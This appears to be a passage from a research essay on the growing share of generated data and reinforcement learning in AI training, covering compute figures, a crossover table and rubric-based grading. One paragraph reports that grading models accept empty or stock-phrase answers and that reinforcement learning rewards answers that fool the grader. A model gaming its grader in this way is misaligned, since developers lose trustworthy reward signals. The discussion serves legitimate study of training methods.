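Generated data can greatly improve a model's abilities while making up a small share of its training, so the share needs separate evidence. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, May 2025) guessed that the o3 run took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, and estimated that companies could increase this amount roughly 30-fold with the chips they already had. In July 2025, xAI said reinforcement learning for Grok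 4 was at pretraining scale, which would make it around half of the total training compute.

Other developers have reported both much smaller and larger shares. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 puts post-training at just over 10% of the cost of pretraining. According to Cursor's announcement, quoted by Digital Applied (2026), post-training its coding model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model, after a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning over the previous version. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, Composer 1.5 had passed the crossover by compute. But it is a specialised model, and code is unusually easy to check.

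Anthropic's newest disclosures do not settle the question for Claude. In September 2026, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it allocates compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of all research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research and development compute. Neither article gives separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

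Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). McCandlish's limit of 10^26 operations for most of the year's Claude models includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A run of that size on H100 chips at 30% of peak speed would cost about $230–280 million at Tramel's rental prices, or at most about 6% of the half-year's spending on research and development compute. Even several such runs would leave most of the budget for experiments, generating data and other work. A share of final training compute therefore describes only a small part of the compute a laboratory uses.

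The share that reinforcement learning would need for a crossover depends on the pretraining data. If each rollout token takes 8 operations per parameter and each pretraining token takes 6, a model pretrained only on human text would reach a crossover in tokens once reinforcement learning took 8/14, or 57%, of operations. The table extends this calculation to mixed pretraining data. Its chip-time figures are based on the earlier assumption that each rollout operation takes twice as long as a pretraining operation.

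| Generated share of pretraining | Share of operations needed for a crossover in tokens | Share of chip time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 73% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 40% | 21% | 35% |

If reinforcement learning took up half of all chip time, a model with 40% generated pretraining data would end up well past the crossover in tokens, but one with 20% would not. A developer with K2-Horizon's mixture would need even less reinforcement learning to reach the crossover. The calculation slightly overstates the share of generated data, because a coding agent's rollouts also contain files and error messages that the agent reads but did not write.

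### Where there is no firm verifier

Progress has been fastest in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence that the gains are narrow.

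Science falls between fields where answers are easy to check and fields where they are not. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that mathematics consists mostly of text, which a computer can often check, whereas checking a scientific claim may require an experiment. Published papers also leave out most of the failed attempts and discussions that led to the result, so a model has fewer examples of the research process to learn from.

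For writing, law and advice, developers can replace the verifier with written criteria. A person or a model lists what a good answer should contain, and a grading model decides whether each item is present. For a letter about an eviction, the criteria might award 5 points for the correct deadline and 3 for mentioning a missing document, and subtract 8 for an invented court case. The total becomes the reward. This breaks one vague judgement into several narrower ones that a model can make more reliably.

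Training with written grading criteria has worked in moderately sized experiments. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) provides 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,500 criteria written by 262 doctors. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with similar criteria. It scored up to roughly 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model whose grader simply gave each answer a rating. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), training on about 5,000 examples raised scores on open-ended tasks, including writing, by 5.2 points.

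The evidence for law is thinner. *PRBench* (2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with over 19,000 grading criteria written by 182 professionals. It shows that experts can write criteria for these fields, but it is a test and does not show that training on the criteria improves models' legal work.

A grading model can be fooled into accepting wrong answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that graders sometimes accepted an answer that consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." In the filtering formula, such errors raise b, the share of wrong answers accepted. Reinforcement learning then tends to raise b further, because it rewards answers that fool the grader and so makes them more common. A test suite can also be fooled, but a developer can usually fix a faulty test more easily than a grading model's judgment.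 The earlier experiment by Banerjee and colleagues is consistent with this concern, because generated preference labels stopped helping after the first few hundred dollars' worth.

Training a model on checkable subjects may also improve it at subjects where answers can't be checked. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other subjects. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, reinforcement learning generally preserved or improved its other abilities, while fine-tuning on written solutions often damaged them. Skill therefore carries over to some extent, and more so when the model learns from its own attempts. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that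 training on mathematics alone could teach a model legal judgement.

If only checkable subjects benefit, generated data could still pass half of all training compute, because a developer can concentrate its compute on those subjects. Composer 1.5 may be an example. But a general-purpose laboratory would have less reason to expand reinforcement learning that far, so the crossover would come later or only in coding models. If written criteria work at scale, nearly any professional task can supply rollouts, and the limit becomes the cost of writing and protecting the criteria.

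### People still write the tasks, and the base

Much of this data still depends on human work. MiniMax's environments use code, problem reports and tests that programmers wrote, and HealthBench depends on doctors. One could reasonably treat rollouts from such tasks as generated text with a human source, like rephrased web pages. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a 500-word problem report may lead to eight attempts of 20,000 tokens each, none of which has to repeat anything a person wrote.

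Models can also write the tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model invented programming problems, solved them and learned from the results, which a program checked by running the code. The model did better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Together with the geometry problems, this suggests that human-written tasks are useful but not necessary in subjects where answers are easiest to check. They are much harder to replace in medicine or law, where someone has to know what a good answer looks like.

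A stronger objection is that *Absolute Zero*'s model had already been pretrained on a large body of text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when each had hundreds. Reinforcement learning had apparently made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) found that much longer training did add new abilities, including the ability to solve some tasks that the base model never solved. The limit in Yue and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come from short training, but even the longer runs needed a base model that could sometimes succeed at related tasks.

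Because of this dependence, developers will probably keep a large amount of human text, but it need not remain the majority of training data. Suppose a developer pretrains each model on 30 trillion human tokens and currently adds 3 trillion tokens of rollouts. If rollouts triple every year, they will match the human text in about two years, around the end of 2028. If a shortage of good tasks and reliable checks limits growth to 1.5-fold a year, they will match it around the middle of 2032.
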